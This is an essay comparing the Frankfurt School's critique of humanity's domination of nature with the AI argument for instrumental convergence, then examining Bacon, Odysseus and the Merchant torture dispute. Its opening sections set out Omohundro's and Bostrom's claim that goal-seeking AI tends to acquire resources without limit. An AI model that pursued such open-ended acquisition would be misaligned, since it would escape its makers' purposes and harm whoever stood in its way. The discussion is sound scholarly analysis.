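# Domination of nature and the convergent drive toward resource acquisition

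## The two bodies of thought and the question between them

The domination of nature is the project of bringing the non-human world wholly under human command and treating it as material for use. Well into the twentieth century, people could still use the phrase approvingly. In the 1940s two German exiles used it as an accusation. They argued that the project had outgrown the needs that once excused it and had brought human beings under command as well. Some sixty years later, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) reached a conclusion similar in form through different reasoning. They argued that a capable enough machine would have reason to gather matter, energy and computing power with no obvious stopping point, almost whatever job its makers gave it.

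Both groups describe a pursuit of power over the world that goes beyond any particular purpose, but they disagree about whether people or machines pursue it because of the society they live in or simply because they have goals. A different society might stop the pursuit if society is the cause. If the cause is having goals, social reform won't be enough, and any remedy has to change the goals themselves or limit whoever pursues them.

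Suppose a farmer drains a marsh to grow more grain. One explanation appeals to rents, grain prices and property law. Another appeals to her goal, since she wants grain and grain needs dry ground. Both can explain a single ditch, but they diverge once her barn is full and she starts draining the next marsh.

### The writers

Max Horkheimer became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in 1931. Later readers call the circle around it the Frankfurt School. Its members practised what they called critical theory, which sets out to show that social arrangements people take for natural and eternal have a history and could change. *The Cunning of Unreason and Nature's Revolt* (Denham 1997) recounts how, in 1933, the state police closed the Institute's headquarters and Horkheimer lost his chair at the University of Frankfurt. The Institute moved to Columbia University in New York,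 and in the early 1940s Horkheimer and the philosopher Theodor Adorno settled in the hills outside Hollywood to write a book together. *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment* (Schmidt 1998) reconstructs what followed. In December 1944 they sent friends and associates a mimeographed typescript of over 300 pages called *Philosophische Fragmente* (Philosophical Fragments). Herbert Marcuse, another member of the School, read it twice and told Horkheimer that there were too many passages he did not understand. The Amsterdam publisher Querido brought out a revised version in 1947 as *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Horkheimer and Adorno use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, with Francis Bacon as its early spokesman for mastering nature through knowledge. The abstract of *Domination by nature* (2025) summarises the book's central claim as the view that active domination over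 nature leads in the end to passive domination by it.

The revision between 1944 and 1947 bears on the question of society or goals. Adorno did most of it, and most of his changes removed Marxist vocabulary. "Capitalism" became "the economic system" and "exploitation" became "enslavement". One sentence in the typescript blamed conformity on working conditions in "class society", which the printed book shortened to "society". Schmidt points out that this turned a claim about class domination into one about all societies at all times. He doubts that Horkheimer and Adorno had changed their minds. Horkheimer, a foreigner in wartime America, was so nervous about looking radical that he once had a colleague cut his most political essay out of a volume before sending it on. So a reader who knows only the 1947 text can, at least in places, mistake a theory of class for a theory of the human condition.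 Caution doesn't explain everything, though, since the 1944 typescript had already broken with much of orthodox Marxism.

William Leiss belongs to the School's second generation. He wrote his dissertation under Marcuse in California, finished it in 1969 and published it in 1972 as *The Domination of Nature*, a history of the idea and its social consequences.

The AI argument begins with *The basic AI drives* (2008), in which the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its general form and its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

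These two lines of thought developed separately. Horkheimer and Adorno worked from Hegel, Marx and Freud, and Brignell (2024), in *Wrong Life / Ethical Life*, adds the sociologist Max Weber as a source for Adorno's idea of instrumental reason. Omohundro drew on microeconomics. In the transcript of his talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he credits John von Neumann and later economists with the theory of rational choice he uses. Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom near Hume and at odds with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that skill in reasoning might bring moral insight. Neither Omohundro's talk nor Bostrom's argument refers to critical theory. If the two sides reached the same conclusion independently, that would be some evidence for it, but whether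 the conclusions are the same depends on what each side means by its words.

### Goals, reason and nature

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If the farmer's final goal is for her family to live well, then the grain, the dry field and the spade are all instrumental. We can tell because she would put down the spade if the grain turned up without the ditch. The distinction is less clear in people. Bostrom observes that human beings seem to value their own survival for itself, while a machine might value its survival only as a means to finishing its task.

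Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental goals. For example, dry ground would help a farmer, a neighbour who wants to breed horses and another who wants to build a chapel. Bostrom argues that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably seek them. One case is what Omohundro calls the resource-acquisition drive, the tendency of goal-seeking systems to gather matter, energy, space, time and computing power unless something counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He gives the example of filing tax returns, which people do for good instrumental reasons but which nobody would call a drive.

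Much of the AI argument concerns an idealised agent, the expected-utility maximiser. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the score is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its utility. Say that the farmer measures utility in sacks of grain. Draining the marsh has a 70 per cent chance of yielding ten extra sacks and a 30 per cent chance of failing, at a cost of five. The score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, against zero for leaving the marsh alone, so she digs. Two features of the sum matter later. She would also dig for a score of 0.1, since any margin over the alternatives is enough. And the herons have no weight in the decision unless U includes a term for them.

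Under the formula, whether she wants ever more depends on what U measures. She can fully meet, or nearly meet, a goal like "enough grain for this winter", but more resources can always help with an open-ended goal like "as much grain as possible".

Instrumental reason is limited to finding effective means and cannot determine which ends are worth having. In 1947, Horkheimer called this "subjective reason", which Denham, quoting him, describes as the ability to calculate probabilities and so match means to a given end. Horkheimer contrasted it with "objective reason", which people in earlier ages trusted to judge the ends as well. A farmer with only instrumental reason can calculate the depth and slope of a ditch, but if asked whether her family needs a fourth barn of grain, she can only report her preference.

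Bostrom means almost the same faculty by "intelligence", which he defines as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He adopts this narrow definition because he wants to predict what machines would do, and he leaves open whether a fully rational agent would need something more. Horkheimer instead wants to explain how reason came to be narrowed in this way. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the opening chapter of their book, he and Adorno write that reason's old ambition to be "purely an instrument of purposes" has only now been fulfilled.

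The critical theorists also use "nature" more broadly than the AI writers need to. They distinguish outer nature, such as the marsh, the weather and the herons, from inner nature, which is the farmer's own impulses, desires and bodily life. To drain the marsh, she has to get up before dawn, stand in cold water and save the seed corn even when she is hungry. Horkheimer held that anyone who helps subjugate outer nature must subjugate the nature in himself to do it, and much of his case against the project rests on what people lose this way. Omohundro's argument has no counterpart to this loss. His machine may have to weigh conflicting goals, but it has no body to discipline and gives up no happiness.

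### Control, acquisition and domination

Control and acquisition are easy to confuse. Control is the ability to make something go as one wants, as when a farmer opens a sluice to drain her field. Acquisition is getting more of something to use, as when she buys the marsh next door. She can do either without the other. A tenant may manage one field well for forty years and never add to it, and an heir may inherit a thousand acres of bog and not know how to drain them.

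Domination is a stronger word, and Horkheimer came to his use of it gradually. Denham shows that in the 1930s he followed Marx and Engels in treating mastery of nature as change and control for a human purpose. He accepted such mastery but objected that a divided society could not exercise it properly. By the 1940s he was condemning a relation in which nature had become mere material and control no longer served a purpose. In "The Revolt of Nature", a chapter of his *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he wrote that nature is now the object of an exploitation with "no aim set by reason, and therefore no limit". By that standard, draining one field is control, and it becomes domination when the farmer can see a marsh only as an undrained field and can't say what the next field is for.

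The AI argument, taken strictly, is about acquisition. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that certain agents will gather resources, and their prediction doesn't require those agents to feel contempt for what the resources used to be. Omohundro says only that such a system would not particularly care whom it hurt in getting them. The absence of contempt may make little difference to the animals harmed, but it matters a good deal to whether the two traditions are explaining the same thing.

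### Contingent and structural

In this report, the pursuit of power over the world is contingent if it is due to social arrangements that could have been different, and structural if it follows from having goals, whatever the society. A farmer's pursuit is contingent if she drains a marsh because her landlord has raised the rent, and would have left it alone under another system of tenure. A contingent pursuit can still be deep-rooted and hard to change, since a social arrangement can last three thousand years even when others are possible. Current writing on AI uses "structural" in much the same way as this report. For example, the subtitle of *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls such goals structural features to manage and not failures to eliminate. Sociologists often use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for harms that come from a society's institutions and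 not from anyone's ill will. This report counts those harms as contingent, because the institutions could have been different.

Even with that settled, people who call domination structural may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would refute each.

One view is that the drive to acquire resources follows from the concept of a goal. Whoever aims at anything has a use for means, and more means are generally better. One way to test this is to imagine an agent without society or rivals and see whether it would still pursue resources. Bostrom does roughly this. He grants that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, such as status, mates and influence. He then imagines a singleton, an agent with no serious rival that can set policy for the whole world alone, and argues that it would still have uses for far more than one planet's resources, including faster computing,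 backup systems and stronger defences. But his conclusion depends on advanced technology that makes expansion easy, as well as on the concept of a goal. He says himself that agents without such technology may often find further acquisition not worth the effort.

A different claim is that domination follows from competition between agents. The farmer would happily keep her marsh, but the neighbours have drained theirs, the price of grain has fallen, and she will lose the farm if she doesn't do the same. Horkheimer made a similar claim in 1935, in a passage Denham quotes. He said that no common plan guides power over nature, and that individuals, groups and nations use it as a weapon in their struggles with one another. The claim applies well beyond capitalism, since rival tribes or rival machines could face the same pressure. It is still weaker than a claim about goals as such, because a binding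 agreement among the farmers or a single owner of the whole valley would remove the pressure. Competition also does not always push agents towards acquisition. Bostrom notes that an agent who starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

Another claim is that domination is a response to conditions every known society has faced: hunger, cold, and having to work to get a living from the land. Marx wrote in *Capital* that human beings must wrestle with nature under all possible modes of production. Horkheimer and Adorno write in *The Concept of Enlightenment* that people "have always had to choose" between submitting to nature and subjecting nature to the self. The historical record can support that "always" as a regularity but not as a law, and a regularity may end when the conditions behind it do. If every farming people on record had drained its marshes, that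 would be strong evidence about farming peoples who were short of food. It would leave open what they would do if they had plenty, and it would be very weak evidence about a machine that had never been hungry.

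## Bacon and mastery over nature in Dialectic of Enlightenment

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno try to explain how people who set out to free themselves from nature's power came to live under a power they had made but could not control. They begin and end with Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English lawyer and Lord Chancellor who wrote several books on how to reform the study of nature. In between, they move from shamans to Homer to the factories of the 1940s, sometimes within a page. They rarely mark where one step of the reasoning ends and the next begins, but the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

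### Knowledge as operation

Bacon complained that the learning of his day had done little for human life. People had discovered printing, artillery and the compass more by luck than by inquiry, and he thought a systematic search would produce far more and make man the master of nature. He therefore judged knowledge by "operation", meaning a procedure that works, rather than by the "satisfaction, which men call truth". He compared knowledge that merely satisfies to a courtesan, who gives pleasure but bears no children.

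Horkheimer and Adorno take this to mean that knowledge and power are the same thing for Bacon. They stress that this kind of knowledge has no natural stopping point. Finding out why a marsh floods can satisfy someone who is curious about it, but not someone who counts as knowledge only what she can do with the marsh, because there is always something more to do with it. Nothing in this knowledge determines who should have it, so merchants can use it as freely as kings, in a factory or on a battlefield. Bacon had promised things that no king could buy, but in Horkheimer and Adorno's view people got more instruments instead. Writing during the Second World War, they update his list of inventions: radio is a refined printing press, the dive bomber is better artillery and remote control is a more reliable compass.

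An engineer who builds pumps for many springs has to ignore what is peculiar to each spring and work with what they share, preferably what she can measure. Horkheimer and Adorno charge that modern thinkers went on to treat the ignored part as unreal, dismissing whatever they could not reduce to number as illusion or leaving it to the poets. They call nature without its qualities a "substrate of domination", meaning the bare stuff underneath a thing's properties, which now matters only as something to work on. They liken enlightened thought to a dictator, who knows people in so far as he can manipulate them.

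Dialectic of Enlightenment contrasts science with magic. A shaman addressed his rites to particular beings, such as the wind, the rain, the snake outside or the demon inside the sick man. He imitated the spirits, changing masks to match them and making gestures to frighten or placate them. Animal sacrifice kept some of this particularity. A hind sacrificed in place of a daughter was already a substitute, but it was holy and no other hind could replace it. A laboratory, by contrast, can use any rabbit. Horkheimer and Adorno call this universal fungibility, meaning that anything can take the place of anything else, and they also find it in the market, where prices make things as different as a marsh and a wagon comparable. They are not nostalgic for magic, which they call a "bloody untruth", and they grant that magicians wanted results as much as scientists do. The difference they see is in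 method, since the magician made himself like the thing he wanted to influence, while the scientist stands further back from it.

Usefulness doesn't explain why people would keep extending their control over nature after their needs are met. A farmer who wants grain can stop when she has enough. Horkheimer and Adorno think the reason is fear. In the earliest religion they can identify, people cried out at something overwhelming and unfamiliar, and the cry became its name. Anthropologists call this power mana. Horkheimer and Adorno insist that the terror had a real basis, since nature was stronger than those people. They see naming the power, telling myths about it and finally explaining it scientifically as successive ways of mastering it, so they regard myth as already a kind of enlightenment. But unlike the need for grain, fear of the unknown lasts as long as anything remains unknown, and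 eventually the mere idea of something outside the system is frightening. They see the same impulse in algebra, where calling the unknown *x* makes it familiar before anyone has found its value.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that fear drives inquiry, because fear is a motive with no built-in limit. But the claim has very little support. Horkheimer and Adorno offer an interpretation of religion instead of evidence about what motivated actual inquirers. Curiosity, vanity or a patron's money would explain a good deal of science without fear.

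### Command over people

Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people could look at nature from a distance only once some of them had others to deal with it for them. They place this change in the age of Homer and the Rig Veda, when, on their account, conquering warriors settled over a defeated population and tied it to the land. A landowner like Odysseus can look out from his castle at a thousand fires in the dark and go to bed, knowing that his servants are guarding the herds from thieves and wild animals. Horkheimer and Adorno borrow Hegel's figure of a lord who puts a bondsman between himself and the thing, so that the lord enjoys it while the bondsman copes with its resistance. On this view, general concepts began as the outlook of people who gave orders, such as a landowner who can know a marsh by its acreage because someone else digs it.

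Fixed property and a class of overlords arose at certain times and places, so they look like a contingent cause. But Horkheimer and Adorno also place the beginning earlier. They write that sorcerers already had power over the tribe, that among early nomads the men tracked game while the women did other work, and that nobody can know how much violence it took to establish even that simple order. The earlier they place the beginning, the less the cause resembles any particular social arrangement, and the harder it is to say whether the process could have gone otherwise.

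An idea's origin also doesn't determine how people can use it now. Even if overlords invented abstraction, a tenant can use arithmetic to show that his landlord has cheated him. Horkheimer and Adorno concede that although rulers meant language, weapons and machines to hold everyone in their grasp, everyone must also be able to grasp these tools, and so thought becomes something different from the domination it served.

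### Odysseus and the Sirens

Horkheimer and Adorno use the twelfth book of the *Odyssey* to argue that whoever commands others must also command himself. On his way home from Troy, Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, and no one who hears their song can escape it. They sing that they know everything that has ever happened on earth, including all that the Greeks and Trojans suffered. Horkheimer and Adorno interpret the song as a temptation to lose oneself in the past. In their reading, the self holds together only through constant effort, and giving up that effort promises joy but leads to death.

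The enchantress Circe has warned Odysseus about the Sirens, and he finds two ways past them. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and orders them to row with all their might. He leaves his own ears open and has the men tie him to the mast, and the stronger the pull of the song, the tighter he has them bind him. When he nods for them to free him, they leave him tied and keep rowing.

In Horkheimer and Adorno's reading, the rowers are workers, who must look ahead and ignore whatever lies to one side. All they know of the song is that it is dangerous. Odysseus is the landowner, and later the bourgeois, who can listen to its beauty because he has made sure he cannot act on what he hears. Like a concert audience, he sits still and calls out his enthusiasm. From this point on, art and manual labour are separated, and both Odysseus and the rowers are worse off. The rowers are close to things, but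 they work under compulsion with their senses blocked, so they cannot enjoy what they do. Odysseus takes no part in the work and eventually loses even his control over it.

Odysseus uses the rope to hold down his inner nature. Horkheimer and Adorno write that humanity had to do itself terrible injuries before it produced the self, which they describe as identical, purpose-directed and masculine, and that every child goes through something similar. They object to what Odysseus had to become for the rope to be his best option, a man who must treat his own happiness as a threat. This harm is easy to miss if one asks only whether he chose well, since he hears the song and still gets home, and an expected-utility maximiser would probably approve. At the turning points of Western civilisation, they argue, people took the control of nature inside and outside themselves, which they had once needed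 in order to live, and made it "the absolute purpose of life".

Horkheimer and Adorno say that the epic "already contains the correct theory", but a poem is poor evidence of how selves came into being, and some details do not fit their reading. The rowers are Odysseus's comrades from the war, and the wax saves their lives as well as his. The poem does show that Greeks of the archaic age could follow a story in which rank, labour and self-restraint are connected, which makes it harder to blame the pattern on capitalism alone. The poem is not evidence about peoples who had no estates and no servants.

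### How the compulsion returns

Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that whoever tries to break the compulsion of nature by breaking nature falls deeper under that compulsion, and that this has been the course of European civilisation. They use "compulsion" to mean the blind necessity of early life, in which people adapted or died. People escaped it through tools, a division of labour, command and self-discipline, but each of them then had to submit to this organisation much as they had submitted to nature. A factory worker in the 1940s had to fit himself to the machine or lose his living, and he had as little say over the market as a hunter had over storms. Horkheimer and Adorno see this as a return of myth. The heroes of myth could not escape fate, and modern people think economic facts are just as impossible to change, although they produce those facts themselves every day.

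Horkheimer and Adorno's best evidence is economic. They observe that a small part of the available working time would now provide for everyone needed to run the machines. The rest of the population survives as an army of the unemployed, and poverty grows along with the capacity to abolish it. If scarcity had caused the compulsion, the compulsion should have eased as scarcity did.

This thought underlies the chapter's return to Bacon on its last pages. Bacon had written that people are "thrall" to nature in necessity and that command over it would free them. Horkheimer and Adorno reply that his utopia has come true on a "telluric scale", meaning over the whole earth, yet people are still in thrall. They conclude that the compulsion Bacon ascribed to unmastered nature must have had another source, which they identify as "power itself".

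Horkheimer and Adorno also give a new meaning to Bacon's phrase about the many things that kings cannot buy and of which their spies bring no news. On the opening pages, these things are future instruments. By the end, they are the lands people came from, meaning nature as it was before science misunderstood it by mastering it, and people can still remember them. Horkheimer and Adorno think knowledge has done what Bacon asked, and they see a real possibility that it could now dissolve power. But they also say that enlightenment is turning into a deception of the masses.

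The doctor's reasoning works only if the suspected cause is gone, and in 1944 it was not. Malaria, smallpox and failed harvests still killed enormous numbers of people, for whom the compulsion of nature was literal. The argument applies better to the United States, where Horkheimer and Adorno were living. People there had gone hungry in the 1930s while farmers ploughed crops under because prices were too low.

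### Bacon's own words

Some recent readers would object to checking the book line by line. The philosopher Fabian Freyenhagen argues in the introduction to the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025) that readers should not separate the book's content from its form. Plamen Andreev, a contributor, treats the book's exaggeration as a deliberate way of giving readers an experience of society as a whole. That is a fair defence of the references to the dictator and the dive bomber, but a weaker defence of the quotations through which Horkheimer and Adorno largely present Bacon.

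The obvious text to compare with *Dialectic of Enlightenment* is Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620, the part of his planned "great instauration", or renewal, of learning in which he laid out his method. Although its aphorisms concern "the interpretation of nature and the empire of man", the first calls man the minister, or servant, and interpreter of nature, who can do and understand only as much as he has observed. In the third, Bacon explains that knowledge and power coincide because nobody can produce an effect without knowing its cause, so anyone who wants to command nature has to obey it. To drain a marsh, for example, a farmer has to dig a ditch that lets the water run downhill.

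Horkheimer and Adorno knew that Bacon tied commanding nature to obeying it, since the passage they quote on their first page includes the condition that people let nature lead them in their inventions. When they quote the passage again at the end of the chapter, they keep the command but drop the condition, which makes the ending stronger and makes Bacon seem more despotic.

Still, Bacon's insistence on obeying nature softens his call to master it less than it may appear to. For him, obedience is a condition of getting what one wants, and it sets no limit on what one may want. It even fits Horkheimer and Adorno's diagnosis, since they argue that using reason to master everything ends in submission to whatever facts are at hand.

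Aphorism 129 of the *Novum Organum* is harder for Horkheimer and Adorno to reconcile with their reading of Bacon. In it, he ranks three kinds of ambition. He considers it vulgar to seek power for oneself in one's own country, and more dignified but no less greedy to seek power for one's country over others. The wholesome and noble ambition is to extend the power of the human race over the universe. Bacon therefore separated power over things from power over people and thought much better of the former. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), he wanted knowledge to serve the glory of God and the relief of man's estate, and Horkheimer and Adorno quote a similar line of his about the "help of man's life".

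Horkheimer and Adorno can answer that Bacon's ranking expresses only a hope. If command over things works through command over people, as they argue, then "the human race" never holds the power. Some people hold it, and others work for them. (Leiss would later press the same question about who "man" is.) Bacon saw that people might misuse the arts. He replied in the same aphorism that they can also misuse courage, strength and wealth, and that sound reason and true religion would govern how they used their power. The weakness in his scheme is that he made effective procedure the test of knowledge but relied on something outside the procedure to determine what the effects should be. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that, by their time, neither religion nor reason could do this any longer.

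Bacon's texts go against the claim in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that he put operation above truth and inaugurated a kind of knowledge valued only for its use in domination. In aphorism 129 he also writes that contemplating things as they are is worthier than all the fruits of invention. The remark about the courtesan comes from *Valerius Terminus*, a work of about 1603 that he left unfinished. In *Lost in the Woods* (2023), Vera Keller reads the same work as expressing Bacon's doubt that people were yet wise enough even to wish reasonably. She points out that household experimenters in his day already had efficient recipes with useful results. Bacon wanted slower, more wasteful inquiry that wandered and put off its usefulness, much as basic research does now. Keller cites an anecdote in which he tells some impatient philosophers that nature is a labyrinth and that they will lose their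 way by hurrying.

Bacon did not strip things of their qualities either. Horkheimer and Adorno admit that he was no mathematician, and they rely on a passage about Galileo to describe how nature was turned into numbers. In *Is Bacon to blame for the evils of our polluted age?*, his defender Nieves Mathews points to notes in which Bacon credits things with a "generative and vivifying power", which a bare substrate would lack.

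In the preface to *Novum Organum*, Bacon asks that the mind never be left to take its own course but be guided at every step, and that the business "be done as if by machinery". Horkheimer and Adorno describe modern thought as an automatic process that imitates the machine. This sentence would have served them better than most of those they chose, because in it Bacon recommends such a process.

### The dispute over torture

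Horkheimer and Adorno remark briefly that the "happy match" Bacon wanted between the mind and nature is a patriarchal marriage. The American historian Carolyn Merchant made a related charge at length in *The Death of Nature* (1980). She argued that Europeans had long pictured the earth as a nurturing mother, and that this restrained them because people are reluctant to dig into a mother for gold. As commerce grew in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, she argued, images of mastery over a disorderly female nature replaced that picture and made mining, drainage and forest clearing seem permissible. Bacon was her chief example. She thought his imagery came from the courtroom and strongly suggested the torture of witches.

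*The Scientific Revolution and The Death of Nature* (Merchant, 2006) quotes the passage that much of this discussion relies on. In 1623, Bacon wrote to James I that one need only "hound nature in her wanderings" to be able to drive her back to the same place later. He added that nobody should have scruples about penetrating "these holes and corners" in search of truth, as the king had shown by his own example. The example was James's book on demons, and James had personally taken part in interrogating and torturing accused witches in Scotland.

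The philosopher Alan Soble answered that Bacon was praising the king for being willing to study witchcraft at all, on the principle that nothing in nature is beneath inquiry. Merchant had omitted from her quotation a clause in which Bacon says nobody yet knows how far supposedly magical effects have natural causes. In 2006 she restored the clause and argued that it did not change Bacon's aim of extracting nature's secrets.

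Much of the quarrel concerns Proteus, a sea god who changes shape when seized and tells what he knows only to a captor who holds on. Bacon took Proteus to stand for matter and the captor for the experimenter, whose "vexations" make matter reveal itself. Pesic, in *Wrestling With Proteus* (1999), sees this as a heroic struggle that tests both sides, with no helpless victim. Merchant (2012), in *Francis Bacon and the ‘vexations of art’*, reports the literary scholar Brian Vickers's argument that Bacon took Proteus's fetters from Virgil, who tells the seeker to bind the god by force, so they need not refer to torture. The dispute was heated on both sides. Park (2008), in *Response to Brian Vickers*, complained that Vickers had taken a few sentences from her long article on another subject and credited her with positions she had argued against.

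The critics are right about Bacon's wording. Merchant agrees that he never wrote of torturing nature or putting it on the rack, and says she never claimed he did. She follows Pesic in tracing the phrase to the philosopher Leibniz, who in 1696 described experiment as the art of putting nature on the rack and credited Bacon with beginning it. Later scholars repeated the phrase, and Ernst Cassirer, in a book published in English in 1953, printed "put to the rack" in quotation marks as if Bacon had said it. In one anecdote, Elizabeth I wants to rack a suspected author, and Bacon advises her to rack his style instead, by giving him pen and paper and comparing the results.

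Merchant nevertheless maintained in 2006 that the essence of the experimental method arose from techniques of human torture transferred to nature. Pesic (2008), in *Proteus Rebound*, objects that she ignores Bacon's scepticism about witchcraft and that the writings of his successors do not bear her out. His objection seems right about origins. Merchant shows that Bacon lived among people who tortured suspects and that an experiment resembles an interrogation, but neither fact shows that experiment came from torture. By 2012 she was claiming less, writing that it may be impossible to say for certain what Bacon meant by "vexation" but that the context favours a "robust, interventionist" sense.

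Keller thinks both camps conflate two stages of the myth. Bacon's captor first puts Proteus in handcuffs and then binds him with chains. In her reading, the handcuffs are the vexing, in which the experimenter heats or confines matter until it goes through changes that would otherwise stay hidden, and has to keep adapting to what it does. This yields knowledge. The chains hold matter in an artificial state for human use, which yields power but little knowledge. On this reading, Pesic is right about the struggle but underrates the domination at the end of it. Keller also thinks Bacon chose the harsher language on purpose. The alchemists of his time liked to say that their art assisted and perfected nature, which Bacon dismissed as pretty words. He wrote that art makes nature do what it would not otherwise have done, and that it makes no difference whether one calls this forcing or assisting.

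Horkheimer and Adorno's argument loses almost nothing if Bacon's defenders are right about torture, because they never accuse him of it. They claim that he wanted sovereignty over nature, and his texts support this. His refusal to distinguish forcing nature from assisting it helps their case even more than talk of torture would have, since it leaves the inquirer no way to tell help from coercion. They do lose the claim that truth meant nothing to Bacon and that he saw matter as featureless. To explain how nature came to be treated as something measurable, they need Galileo and his successors.

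Horkheimer and Adorno's argument depends less on Bacon than the space they give him suggests. They call him a herald who understood the scientific temper that came after him, so their argument could be right or wrong whether or not the criticisms of Bacon are fair. It rests mainly on claims about fear and about command over people, for which Bacon provides hardly any evidence.

Merchant disagrees with Horkheimer and Adorno about when the domination of nature began, and this matters more than Bacon's metaphors. She dates the decisive change to between 1500 and 1700 and connects it with the growth of a market economy, though she does not say that the economy caused the new ideas. If she is right, Bacon stood close to the beginning of the domination of nature, and earlier societies had restrained it. Horkheimer and Adorno find the whole pattern already in the story of Odysseus's ship, more than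 two thousand years before Bacon.

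## Whether Dialectic of Enlightenment makes domination inevitable

If the pattern of domination was already complete aboard Odysseus's ship, it is hard to say when people could have avoided it. Many readers have concluded that Horkheimer and Adorno thought domination was unavoidable, because thinking itself leads human beings to dominate nature and one another. Others, quoting the same chapter and sometimes the same page, reply that the book describes a kind of society, which people made and could replace.

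### Passages on each side

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno write that people "have always had to choose" between submitting to nature and subjecting it to the self, which seems to leave no third course. A few pages later they mention, almost in passing, the mastery of nature "without which mind does not exist". They think a concept works like a tool. Someone who thinks "marsh" has already picked out what this wet ground shares with other wet ground, so she has begun to handle the ground before she digs. They also doubt that humanity could stop fleeing necessity without giving up knowledge. In the preface to the whole book, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Stanford translation, 2002), they write that a tendency to self-destruction has been part of rationality from the start.

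Other passages suggest that domination is not inevitable. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* calls the powerlessness of factory workers the logical consequence of industrial society, but adds that this necessity is "not conclusive" because it remains tied to domination. Near the end of the same chapter, it blames a "social context which induces blindness", not technology as such, for standing in the way of a better life. The preface promises a positive concept of enlightenment, free of blind domination. It also acknowledges that the book assumes, without proving it, that a free society needs enlightened thinking.

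These passages contradict each other less than the dispute over them suggests, because they mostly concern different things. Horkheimer and Adorno treat the distance that any thinking creature puts between itself and nature as necessary, but they treat the workers' powerlessness and society's use of its machines as contingent. One could consistently hold that minds always exert some control over nature and that people need not rule other people. The German word *Herrschaft* makes the difference easy to miss, since it covers both a landlord's rule over tenants and command of natural forces, and translators choose between "power", "mastery" and "domination".

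Horkheimer and Adorno don't fully separate the domination of nature from the domination of people. They write that the institutions of domination have always rebounded on society from the subjugation of nature. If this rebound is unavoidable, so is rule over people. But they say only that it has always happened, and they never explain why controlling nature must lead to controlling people.

### The wording of 1944 and 1947

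Adorno removed much of the Marxist vocabulary before the book went to print, but his revisions do not explain the tension between its fatalist and hopeful sentences. The Stanford edition notes where the printed text departs from the typescript, and it records no variant for the key sentences about having to choose, mind and mastery, a necessity that is not conclusive, and the social context. Horkheimer and Adorno therefore wrote both the fatalist and the hopeful sentences while they were still using "class society" and "monopoly", and kept both after those words were removed.

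The wording around these sentences did become less tied to capitalism. "The technology of monopoly" became "industrial technology", so a remark about one stage of capitalism now seems to apply to industry anywhere. Dread, first described as a sign of "class domination", became a sign of the consolidated power of the privileged in the printed version. But Adorno did not always revise in this direction, and in the chapter on Odysseus he once replaced "exploitation" with "capitalist economy".

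Even the typescript, though, did not tie domination to capitalism alone. Where the printed Odysseus chapter mentions society's predicament, the typescript has the predicament of "the whole of class history", which in the Marxist sense goes back to the first societies with masters and slaves. The 1944 version therefore attributed the predicament to something much older than capitalism, but still created by people.

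Schmidt attributes the changes to caution. Willem van Reijen and Jan Bransen, in a commentary printed with the Stanford translation, think they also reflect a change of theory. Friedrich Pollock, the Institute's economist, had argued in the early 1940s that business, state and party leaders in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had fused into a new ruling class. He held that this class ran the economy by administrative decision and that markets had lost their central role. His colleague Franz Neumann replied that the German economy still depended on profit and competition, and that capitalism without them was a contradiction in terms. By 1942 Horkheimer was following Pollock. If Pollock was right, "monopoly" and "capital" misidentified who held power, and a vaguer phrase like "those in control" was more accurate.

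Both explanations may be true, and neither makes domination inevitable. A ruling class that governs by decree is as much a social arrangement as one that governs through the market. Pollock's theory did, however, remove the expectation that abolishing private capital would make people free.

### Society as the cause

The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends the social reading at length, arguing that reason shrank to a mere instrument because some people first ruled others. Its best evidence comes from Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*, which says that man's eagerness to extend his power "does not arise directly from his own nature, but from the structure of society". The essay also addresses the phrase hardest to reconcile with this reading, "the identity of domination and reason", which closes the chapter on Kant and the Marquis de Sade. The preceding sentence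 describes a humanity that no longer needs to distort anything because it is no longer distorted itself. On this reading, the identity is a historical condition that could end. People would have to stop dominating others, themselves and outer nature together, since each form of domination sustains the rest.

Horkheimer's sentence is very clear, but it comes from a book that, as Schmidt reports, he dismissed as an "exoteric" version of more serious work. *Redeeming Reason* is also openly partisan, and concedes that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* contradicts itself on several crucial questions. Its historical argument is less convincing than its quotations. It relies on Joseph Schmucker's observation that, throughout recorded history, people have struggled with nature in societies already shaped by domination. If the struggle with nature and social domination have always occurred together, we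 cannot tell from the historical record which produced the other. The essay then finds early forms of capitalism's basic structures across several millennia. This keeps the cause social, but applies "capitalism" to so much of history that the term no longer distinguishes much.

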